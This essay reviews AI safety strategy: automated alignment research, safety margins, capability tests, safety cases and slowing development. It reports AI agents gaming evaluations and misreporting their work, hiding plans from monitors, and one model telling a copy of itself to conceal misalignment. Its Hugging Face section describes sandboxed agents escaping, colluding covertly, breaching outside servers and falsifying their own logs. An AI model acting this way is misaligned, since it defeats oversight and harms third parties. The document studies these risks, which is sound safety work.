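For each failure, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, wrote the code and tested it on a small open model. Each attempt was limited to about 30 minutes on one graphics chip. The agents could build on one another's results, but they were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

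An attempt's score depended on how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed. A model that starts at 60% on a test and reaches 80% has closed half the gap. The agents optimised the geometric mean of this figure over three to five tests. A method that closes half the gap on two tests and none on a third has a geometric mean of zero, so a method could not score well by improving results on only one test. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

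The agents made progress on all ten failures. In every case the top method also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents never saw, and gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The gains also mostly held up in Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through adversarial scenarios over several turns. The variety of tests mattered, because the improvement did not generalise when agents optimised only one test.

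Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers averaged two and a half years in AI safety, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150.

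The team, mostly from Anthropic, does not treat this as a direct comparison. The humans submitted their ideas without seeing how they performed, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero, so the human baseline was quite low. Researchers at the leading companies, with more time and better resources, might have set a higher one.

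In a second, fairer comparison, the team gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from and let another 30 choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. For failures with good tests, the agents apparently did not need an experienced person to suggest where to start, though people still had to choose the failures and build the tests.

The part of the study closest to Carlsmith's safety loop used a somewhat weaker model to improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent around 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version reached 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model.

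This is progress on cost and speed. But Anthropic could already reach 72% by its usual methods, so the experiment did not bring any new system within the company's safety range. Sonnet 5 was also optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score. To show that AI labour had extended the safety range, a developer would need to make a system safe that it could not have made safe without that labour, and have good reason to believe it had succeeded.

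An automated monitor and a full review flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, for signs of cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In others, the agent imitated the format of a test in the training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. However, Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring itself.

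The method also has no obvious way to handle failures nobody has thought to test for. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days, so a single trial would take far longer than 30 minutes. Chen and colleagues fear that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

### Safety research without a score

Researchers have to decide which question to ask and when to abandon an approach without a test score to guide them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined these parts of research with "shadow evaluations". They gave an AI agent the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answer. Researchers who wrote the paper, and had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's result as they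 would a conference submission.

The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when the data a model receives have changed from what it usually receives. Opus 4.8 had six days for each, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and further credit for experiments.

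The authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, called one agent's experiments and methodological choices on personas "bizarre". Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto objected that the other agent had concluded that no such signal existed after testing a few without success.

Yet the agents did all the engineering. They reviewed large amounts of literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a forecast about this had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The authors also thought the agents' first hypotheses were similar to their own, and that a few minor findings were interesting.

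Most of the problems came from poor judgment. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both runs left more than half of the model budget unspent, even though neither paper met the agent's own standard. The agents received automated reviews that identified many of the flaws human experts later found. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have reconsidered the design.

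Nearly all of these failures recurred when one project was repeated with a different model and software, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, so a fault in the original software is a less likely explanation. But the test covered only two research questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier AI development needs open-ended research, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models.

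Both studies used Opus 4.8, so their results are fairly comparable. The model could search for a better training method when someone had already defined success, but did poor work when it had to define success itself. Chen and colleagues' result is encouraging if extending the safety range mostly means fixing known failures, but Kirgis and colleagues' result matters more if the work requires new ideas about failures that nobody has seen yet.

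### Work that looks right and is wrong

The papers in the shadow evaluations took up the reviewers' time, but they were so obviously bad that nobody would have relied on them to declare a system safe. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about what happens when AI-written research becomes convincing.

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to align the next. Before deploying a new generation, the developer needs an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new system is not scheming. The current agents and their human colleagues produce the evidence for this assessment. Bowkis and colleagues argue that it could be catastrophically wrong even if those agents are not scheming.

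Their argument rests on tasks with no clear standard of success, where human judgment is systematically flawed. For example, nobody can safely put a dangerous system in a position to do serious harm and see whether it does any. Researchers have to test something else, such as honesty in a laboratory setting, and then judge how much they can infer about the real danger from the result. If people train agents on their own flawed judgments, the agents learn to make errors that those people do not notice, because training removes only the errors that reviewers can spot.

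AI systems may also make mistakes that a human reviewer would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that gives a file a name revealing that it contains a test for scheming. The model under test could read the name and behave well because it knows it is being tested.

Even correct studies can mislead when someone combines their results. Suppose five studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly finding a system safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 100,000. If all five depend on the same mistaken assumption, that chance could be as high as 10%. Agents with the same training are especially likely to share an assumption, and shared assumptions are harder to find among a large number of AI-written studies.

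Simpler work already provides some evidence of the problem. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but it isn't clear how long that will last.

In most sciences, later work eventually corrects such errors. But a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake, and there might be no later work to correct it. Chen and colleagues' experiments avoid much of this difficulty by using fixed tests to determine whether a method works. But somebody still has to judge whether the tests measure what matters, and Bowkis and colleagues distrust this kind of judgment.

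Carlsmith is more hopeful. He notes that difficulty checking results also slows the automation of capability research and other sciences, so companies have commercial reasons to work on it. He would start with safety research that people can check with experiments or mathematical proofs, and use large amounts of it to improve the methods for checking everything else. This order seems sensible, but it assumes that people can learn enough about the rest from the checkable research, and that there is time to do the two in sequence.

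### Internals, hardening and agreements

Another way to raise the limit is to understand what happens inside AI systems. A developer who could read a system's goals directly would depend less on its behaviour in tests. To defend against jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues' agents combined further training with edits to an internal feature that governs whether a model refuses a request. Human researchers had identified this feature in 2024.

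The agent on Nguyen's question tried something more ambitious, looking inside a model for signals that the incoming data had changed. It tested six measures, found no advantage and reported the negative result in a paper. Its own automated reviewer objected that six failures did not show there was nothing to find. So an AI system applied an existing human discovery about model internals in one case and failed to make a new one in the other.

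Hardening the outside world extends the safety range without changing the AI system. A system that can't break into other computers has fewer ways to escape or acquire resources. Carlsmith suggests that AI systems could find and repair software flaws at very large scale and help prove mathematically that important programs are secure. OpenAI's agents used this skill offensively when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Defenders with similar agents might have found the same weaknesses first.

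After a flaw is found, someone still has to write a patch that doesn't break anything else, and everyone who runs the software has to install it. An attacker needs only one unpatched machine. AI labour also helps attackers, so whether the limit rises depends on which side uses it sooner and better.

The defenses Carlsmith lists against biological attack include cheap and rapid diagnostic tests, better disease surveillance, protective equipment, faster vaccine development and far-UVC, a form of ultraviolet light that can disinfect indoor air. These are possibilities, and he reports no results for them. AI could greatly speed up vaccine design, but factories still have to make the vaccine and people still have to take it, so these physical steps may take up most of the time.

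AI labour can also help with risk evaluation and capability restraint. This helps developers keep the frontier below the limit, though it doesn't raise the limit itself. Carlsmith thinks forecasting is a promising use because forecasts eventually turn out right or wrong, which gives a clear training signal. Human forecasters could benefit from this help, given the failed predictions about the agents' engineering skills. Chen and colleagues propose training a model on past generations of AI systems to predict which new failures will appear in the next generation.

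Negotiation and verification are further from a practical test. Carlsmith imagines AI systems that find deals acceptable to both sides, help to design monitoring devices for computer chips, or inspect a company's work without revealing its secrets. The monitor in Chen and colleagues' experiments is a very small example of the last idea. It checked each agent's code against a list of rules and approved that exact version, and the scoring system ran only approved versions. An agreement between companies or governments would be much harder to police, because the parties could hide work from the inspector. Carlsmith adds that it is unclear how much AI labour would help if the main obstacle to a global pause is a lack of political will.

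### What more computing power buys

Safety research competes with customers and capability research for computing power, so a developer could simply give it more. In Gan's scenario, which he built from assumed figures, the gains shrink quickly. He sets the speed of learning, relative to normal, at

0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share / 5%)

The constant represents what a developer learns without dedicated computing power, such as lessons from systems already in use. The square root produces the diminishing returns. The table applies this formula to the knowledge the final system requires, which is 4.05 on Gan's scale, and adds two cases in which research is twice as productive.

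| Share of computing power for safety | Productivity of research | Learning speed | Months to halve later hazard | Months to gain the required knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Normal | 1 | 8.0 | 47 |
| 20% | Normal | 1.5 | 5.4 | 31 |
| 55% | Normal | 2.16 | 3.7 | 22 |
| 100% | Normal | 2.74 | 2.9 | 17.2 |
| 5% | Doubled | 2 | 4.0 | 24 |
| 100% | Doubled | 5.47 | 1.5 | 8.6 |

In the 55% case, a developer moves all of its capability research over to safety. Doubling research productivity halves the 17.2-month minimum to 8.6 months. If AI made safety research 2.74 times as productive, a developer using 5% of its computing power for safety could match the effect of using all of it for safety.

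This makes AI labour look like a very good investment, but "productivity" in Gan's model covers the whole process from idea to protection. An agent that writes experiments twice as fast doesn't double productivity if people still check the results at the old speed. The square root is also an assumption, and returns might diminish more slowly if AI agents can turn extra computing power into useful research more efficiently than human teams.

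Neither formal model assumes by default that AI helps safety research more as capability grows. Fudenberg and Koh fix the speed at which the safety threshold rises. Gan's equations allow safety research to become more productive as the frontier advances, and part of his paper considers that case. His main scenario holds that productivity constant, even though AI makes capability research ten times as fast by the end for a given amount of computing power. Learning about safety also depends on safety's share of computing power, not the total, so it gains nothing when the total grows eightfold over 18 months.

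The scenario changes if AI speeds up safety research by the same factor as capability research, rising to ten at the end. If the developer still goes at full speed, uses 5% of its computing power for safety, and faces the same hazards, its safety knowledge reaches 3.34 after 18 months, compared with 1.55 in the original scenario. The frontier passes the limit just before month 17, about two months later than before. At month 18 the limit is at about 0.86 on the capability scale instead of 0.53.

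Despite this big improvement, the developer still ends up outside its safety range, because capability research keeps the advantage of growing computing power and the hazard of each new system rises steeply. To stay inside the range in this scenario, AI has to help safety research more than it helps capability research, or the developer has to slow down as well. This result, like the rest of the scenario, depends on Gan's assumed numbers.

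### The sweet spot

AI labour can help only if developers can use it safely. Carlsmith's "sweet spot" is the span of capability in which frontier systems can radically improve the security factors but still have no realistic option of disempowering humanity, given the precautions against it. For AI labour to extend the safety range, systems must become capable enough to help a lot before they reach the range's current limit. Otherwise, developers have to leave the range to get the help that would have extended it.

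The current limit here means the limit when the frontier arrives, which may be higher than today's. Gan's original scenario gives a rough sense of how much the timing depends on where large AI help begins. At full speed, the frontier overtakes the limit just before month 15, at about 0.49 on the capability scale. If large AI help begins at 0.2, the frontier gets there shortly before month 10, and the developer has about five months to use the help before the frontier leaves the safety range. If it begins at 0.4, the developer has about one month. If it begins at 0.5, there is no sweet spot, because the frontier has already passed the limit.

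The span's width depends partly on existing precautions. Better computer security, for instance, lets developers use more capable systems without giving them a way to escape. The span may also differ between tasks. Carlsmith suggests that AI systems might need less capability to be useful for coordination than for alignment research, in which case they could help with agreements first.

The "spicy zone", as he calls it, lies beyond the sweet spot. AI systems there could disempower humanity, and people rely on them to choose not to. Developers could still use AI labour in this zone if they had made enough progress in shaping the systems' motives, but doing so would be much more frightening because a mistake about those motives could be fatal.

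Developers could miss this opportunity in several ways. Systems may become dangerous before they become very useful, or the frontier may cross the sweet spot too fast for their help to matter. Developers may also fail to get useful safety work out of capable systems, or fail to notice that they are in the sweet spot. Opus 4.8 is some evidence that systems have begun to help, since a released model can already reduce failures that people know how to measure, but its performance on open-ended questions makes it hard to call this a radical improvement.

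### A halt and better human researchers

Some people doubt that there is a sweet spot worth planning around. Carlsmith quotes Leahy and colleagues, who argue that the plan contains an "ordering error" because people must solve alignment before they can safely and effectively use AI systems to solve it. On this view, a system capable of important alignment research is already dangerous, and its developers cannot reliably tell whether its research is sound or sabotaged.

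In January 2024, MIRI set out a strategy that does not depend on AI labour. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction, so it sought an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood such systems drastically better and could keep them out of malicious or careless hands. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI named public communication and policy change as its new top priority and expressed some hope for a halt lasting "a very long time".

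Two of MIRI's leading figures, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, went further and believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, for instance by "uploading" (reproducing a human brain in a computer), and leave alignment to the resulting smarter researchers. Hope for technical alignment research varied within MIRI, and one colleague published a dissent arguing that the organization should keep a substantial focus on research.

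One advantage of the plan is that an enhanced human would probably start out with human motives, whereas an AI system's motives are in doubt. Soares also argued that regulators would struggle to tell when it had become safe to resume AI development, while success in enhancing human intelligence would be much easier to recognise. An uploaded researcher could work at high speed and in many copies, so the plan could eventually provide some of the advantages of AI labour.

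The plan's weakness is that the halt would have to last long enough for the enhancement to work and for the enhanced researchers to then solve the problem. MIRI judged that policy efforts of this kind were very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to.

Carlsmith supports careful work on human enhancement, but doubts that the world will manage a sustained global pause and doesn't want to rely on one. He also argues more generally that building an automated researcher as good as the top human experts is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. So if humans could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could build the automated researcher first and then have its help. Humans may also be able to build the automated researcher in some cases where they could never have built a safe superintelligence directly.

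This is a good reply to someone who thinks unaided humans could solve the problem with enough time. It is less effective against Soares and Yudkowsky, who doubt that present-day humans can do even the first part. Carlsmith expects that any AI system capable of causing a loss of control could also do alignment research at the level of top human experts. But this doesn't establish that the useful capability arrives before the dangerous one, as the sweet spot requires.

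The two plans overlap. AI systems could help develop the brain-scanning and neuroscience that uploading requires, which might shorten the halt. Carlsmith also argues that automated research would be worthwhile even if the pessimists are right, because it could produce evidence that the problem is as hard as they say, and such evidence would make governments more likely to agree to a halt.

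## Finding out where the safety range ends

A developer cannot observe its safety margin directly. It has to estimate both the frontier and the limit, and either estimate can be wrong, so a margin that looks comfortable may already be negative.

### How large a margin to keep

Suppose a developer estimates its margin at 10 units on an invented scale, and its errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 10. About two thirds of the errors are then smaller than 10 units. There is a 16% chance that the developer has overestimated the margin by more than 10 units and is already past the limit.

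To bring the chance down to 5%, the developer needs an estimated margin of about 16.4 units, or 1.645 standard deviations. For a 1% chance, it needs 23.3 units. The developer could also reach 5% with less restraint by measuring better, keeping the margin at 10 units and reducing the standard deviation to about 6.1.

The error comes partly from the frontier and partly from the limit. If the two errors are independent and have standard deviations of 6 and 8, the combined error has a standard deviation of √(6² + 8²) = 10.

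| Error in the frontier | Error in the limit | Combined error | Chance of being past the limit with an estimated margin of 10 | Margin needed for a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 10 | 16% | 16.4 |
| 3 | 8 | 8.5 | 12% | 14.1 |
| 6 | 4 | 7.2 | 8% | 11.9 |
| 6 | 8, from the same cause | 14 | 24% | 23.0 |

Halving the error in the estimated limit of the safety range helps more than halving the error in the estimated frontier, but most available tests measure the frontier. In the bottom row, a single cause produces errors in opposite directions. For example, if a system hides some of its abilities, its developer will underestimate the frontier and probably overestimate how capable a system the developer can control.

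In practice, capability tests may also be more likely to underestimate a system than to overestimate it, and underestimating is the dangerous error. A system that completes a task without cheating has shown that it can do the task, but one that fails may still have an ability that the testers didn't bring out.

### Capability tests near their ceiling

METR measures a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its current tasks are unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours, and the best systems had reached that range by May 2026.

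In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task ruled out. The result depended heavily on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
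| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons doubled every four months, that difference would equal about a year and a half of progress.

Even without cheating, the figures depend on statistical choices. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less. This change is small compared with the uncertainty about Sol, but it affects the trend as well as the individual values.

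METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable way to fill the gap, but one purpose of testing a new system is to find out whether it has departed from the trend.

### Trends and thresholds

Forecasts from trends can also be wrong because the margin may not follow the recent trend of either quantity. In Gan's scenario, which uses assumed numbers, a straight line through the first six months would put the crossing several years away, but it happens just before month 15.

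A longer and more consistent record of the frontier would help. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) proposes a series of capability thresholds, with developers demonstrating sufficient safeguards before they pass each one. It would define the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. The proposal builds on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) summarises the essay as calling for developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on the improvements in monitoring needed before each threshold.

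One advantage of perplexity is that a model cannot easily improve its score by exploiting a badly designed task. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and do not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own values over time, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from the company's internal code. Perplexity also stays the same when a developer gives a model internet access, even though this raises the capability frontier in Carlsmith's terms.

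A developer also needs a rule for what to do when the evidence is ambiguous. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, sets a "Critical" capability level for cybersecurity. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased Astra model had reached this level, a determination it had made on 7 August. *Path to Astra* records that on 1 September OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level.

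OpenAI therefore acted on the upper end of its estimate before it had settled the question. As a result, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), a significant number of Astra workloads had to wait for more secure environments, and the expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power used to run the models it covered. The caution turned out to be justified, but one case is not enough to estimate how often such a rule gives false alarms.

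The designation is better evidence of where the frontier is than of where the limit of the safety range is. A model at the Critical level may still be within the safety range if its developer has strong enough safeguards, so the developer also has to find out how the model behaves and whether the safeguards work.

### Systems that recognise a test

Tests of a system's motives put it in situations where it could misbehave and record what it does. The results are harder to interpret than those of capability tests, because a system that behaves well may have good motives or may have recognised that it was being tested.

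METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. In incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model also tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it somewhat reassuring that this misbehaviour was visible, since OpenAI had noticed it and would presumably notice something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. METR would worry more if future models showed far fewer problems, because they might have learned to evade detection.

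A clean test result is therefore ambiguous. Scores could improve by the same amount whether a developer fixed the underlying problem or accidentally taught its model to hide it. METR says evaluators cannot tell which happened from an ordinary test before release, because telling them apart requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

OpenAI's September guidelines try to deal with part of the problem. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, with set levels at which the developer stops. They also recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it. These measures work best while a model still writes down what it has noticed, and models may do this less as they improve.

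Tests can also miss problems that no system is hiding. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on tasks for a long time. Employees encountered failures that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI suspended access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. The original tests were too narrow, because a model that works for longer has more opportunities to do something unwanted.

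### The Hugging Face incident

The July break-in at Hugging Face resulted from a capability test. To measure its models' full cyber abilities, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards it uses in its products and relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain them. The test was therefore safe only if the sandbox could contain models whose hacking ability OpenAI was still trying to measure.

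It could not, and OpenAI had several signs of this beforehand. OpenAI's August technical report describes most of the sequence of events.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know how significant this was |
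| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents in a cyber evaluation | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken control of an internal software service | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity in the same kind of service | OpenAI investigated, and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

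The agents regained access to the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They then gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and three days later an alert led OpenAI to discover its own part in it.

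Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on warnings. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. In May and June, someone saw agents communicating and reaching the internet when they were supposed to do neither. Seeing this required no advance in the science of AI motives, but the company did not respond by lowering its estimate of what its sandbox could contain.

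Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigated the agents' behaviour independently. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. By working together, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Even a perfectly accurate evaluation of a single agent would therefore have underestimated what the agents OpenAI was running could do together.

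The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board belonged to a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most agents already had an answer that the scorer would have accepted, but they kept going because they wrongly believed it would also check how they had obtained the answer.

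Some agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. This is worrying for risk evaluation generally, because investigators rely on these records to find out what a system did.

The investigation has limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although the researchers state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. The earlier incidents during training were outside their scope.

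OpenAI says the guardrails in its products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. If so, the same models might have been within OpenAI's safety range under better precautions. Where the safety range ends depends on which safeguards a developer has switched on, and an evaluation may need to switch some of them off.

OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes and monitoring after July, but on 20 September a model in training got past its network isolation and reached the internet again. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of containment.

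### Safety cases

A safety case combines the separate kinds of evidence into one argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that it covers deployment in a given context. A developer has to state what it proposes to do, which outcomes would be unacceptable and why each is unlikely. This is more demanding than listing test scores, because someone has to explain how the scores support the conclusion.

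Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, divide the possible arguments into four types:

- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions.
- Control: the system could not cause one given the restrictions around it.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause one but reliably behaves as intended.
- Deference: AI advisers that are at least as credible as human experts judge the system to be safe.

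They expect developers to move down this list as systems become more capable. Arguments from inability, the first type, are already becoming harder to use, as Sol shows. They require tests that the system fails even after its developer has tried hard to bring out its abilities, and METR could not reliably measure what Sol can do. OpenAI's July evaluation depended on an informal argument from control, which the sandbox did not support. An argument from trustworthiness has to show that the system isn't scheming, which Clymer and colleagues think will probably require fundamental research advances.

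A safety case needs an acceptable level of risk. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a 0.1% chance of catastrophe during a deployment. It is difficult to show that the risk is that low. If an argument depends on ten independent premises and each is 99% likely to be true, there is about a 10% chance that at least one is false. If one is false, the argument no longer shows that a catastrophe won't happen, although it still might not. Each premise would have to be about 99.99% likely to be true to reduce the chance of any being false to 0.1%.

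The writer of a safety case may also leave out a danger, and the reviewer may not notice. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that an outside team write an opposing "risk case" and that regulators or other evaluators weigh both. They also want auditors to keep checking the argument after deployment and to withdraw approval if new evidence contradicts it. Such a rule would have been useful on 27 June, when the run continued despite evidence that the sandbox was failing.

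MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that the lists of worrying scenarios and early warning signs in safety frameworks are incomplete in potentially fatal ways, because a sufficiently alien system may do things that nobody could have expected. MIRI proposes estimating the total risk to society instead, and halting any approach whose risk exceeds its expected benefits. The criticism is fair, but an estimate of total risk has to include the same unexpected dangers, and MIRI's alternative does not make them easier to estimate.

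OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run using reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful results) continues. This moves the decision earlier, since a system can do damage in training, before anyone proposes to release it. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because the complexity of new capability levels makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. By November it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage. It also said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards.

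### Bumpers and the problem of passing

Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* predicts that developers will rely heavily on trial and error with early AI systems that have roughly the abilities of human experts. It expects that when these systems arrive, the understanding of alignment will be more like today's machine-learning engineering than aerospace engineering.

The developer trains a model and audits it at several points, using many methods in parallel, including inspecting its internals and trying to provoke misbehaviour. If an audit finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the likely cause, rewinds the training as far as necessary and tries again. The developer keeps monitoring the model after release and repeats this process if a serious warning sign appears. The hope is that fairly few rounds will produce a model that shows no warning signs, and that such a model is very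 likely to be aligned.

The essay acknowledges that the bumpers approach gives up most of the ability to make highly confident arguments for safety, but developers can start now with existing tools. The two approaches overlap, since a safety case could include passed audits as evidence. They differ most when nobody can write a convincing case. OpenAI's documentation rule would then stop the training run, while the bumpers approach would let developers proceed if they expect to catch mistakes in time.

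The Hugging Face incident gives some support to each approach. OpenAI eventually caught the agents, and the damage was recoverable, as the bumpers approach requires. But the alert that led to their discovery came eight days after the intrusion into Hugging Face began, and more capable agents might do irreversible harm in less time. A proper safety case would have required OpenAI to show beforehand that its sandbox could contain the agents, though a confident author might have wrongly concluded that it could.

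Anthropic itself raises the most important objection, which is that repeated testing selects for systems that pass the tests. Suppose a developer thinks its training method is equally likely to be good or bad, where a good method produces misaligned models 20% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time. Its audits catch 90% of misaligned models and never flag an aligned one. If the first model passes, the chance that it is misaligned is about 11%. If three models fail and the fourth passes, the chance that the fourth is misaligned is about 45%, assuming the attempted fixes did nothing. The three failures suggest the method is bad, so the model that passed may well be a misaligned one the audits missed.

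The numbers are invented, and good fixes would improve them. But a fix can make matters worse if it teaches the model to evade the audit without changing its aims. By the essay's estimate, a developer with excellent versions of all the proposed methods could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times without weakening them much, while one with only two or three could fail after a few rounds. The estimate assumes that the methods fail for different reasons, but a model that recognises tests in general could pass several at once.

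To check for this, Anthropic proposes that researchers build misaligned models designed to get past every bumper. If one succeeds, the developer's defences are inadequate, but if none does, the evidence for safety is only indirect, because the researchers can try only a small fraction of the ways a model could be misaligned. According to the essay, the approach will probably also start to fail once systems are substantially better than humans at reasoning about AI safety, since they may find ways past the bumpers that no human tester would have thought of.

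## What a slowdown buys

An accurate estimate of the safety margin is of little use to a developer that cannot slow down. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses Carlsmith's model to make this point. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking.) Much of safety research consists of tests for dangerous capabilities, audits of systems' motives, and methods of oversight, all of which become much less useful if nobody can act on a bad result.

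Capability restraint also gives safety research more time. The simplest case is a single developer, or a single regulator in charge of the whole frontier, with no rival that could take advantage of the delay.

### The case for going slower

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith starts from the fact that safety progress takes time. At each stage, developers have to learn how to handle the next systems before they build them. AI labour speeds this up, but AI researchers also achieve more with more time. Some people oppose restraint while admitting that humanity's survival might depend on it. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, thinks their plan amounts to dying if survival does require restraint.

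He argues most strongly for "building the brakes", which means gaining the ability to slow down if the evidence gets worse. Someone who thinks the limit of the safety range is probably far away could accept this without wanting to slow down today.

A developer acting alone can slow down in two ways. It can "burn a lead" by using its head start for safety work until its rivals have nearly caught up, so a six-month lead gives it at most about six months. Or it can drop out of the race and fall behind, perhaps while still publishing safety research that others can use.

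A national regulator can slow every company in its country at once, and Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about this approach. Companies would still compete and keep secrets, but each would have to submit a safety case before its next potentially dangerous step. The body that approves or rejects the safety case would not build AI itself, just as the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft without making them.

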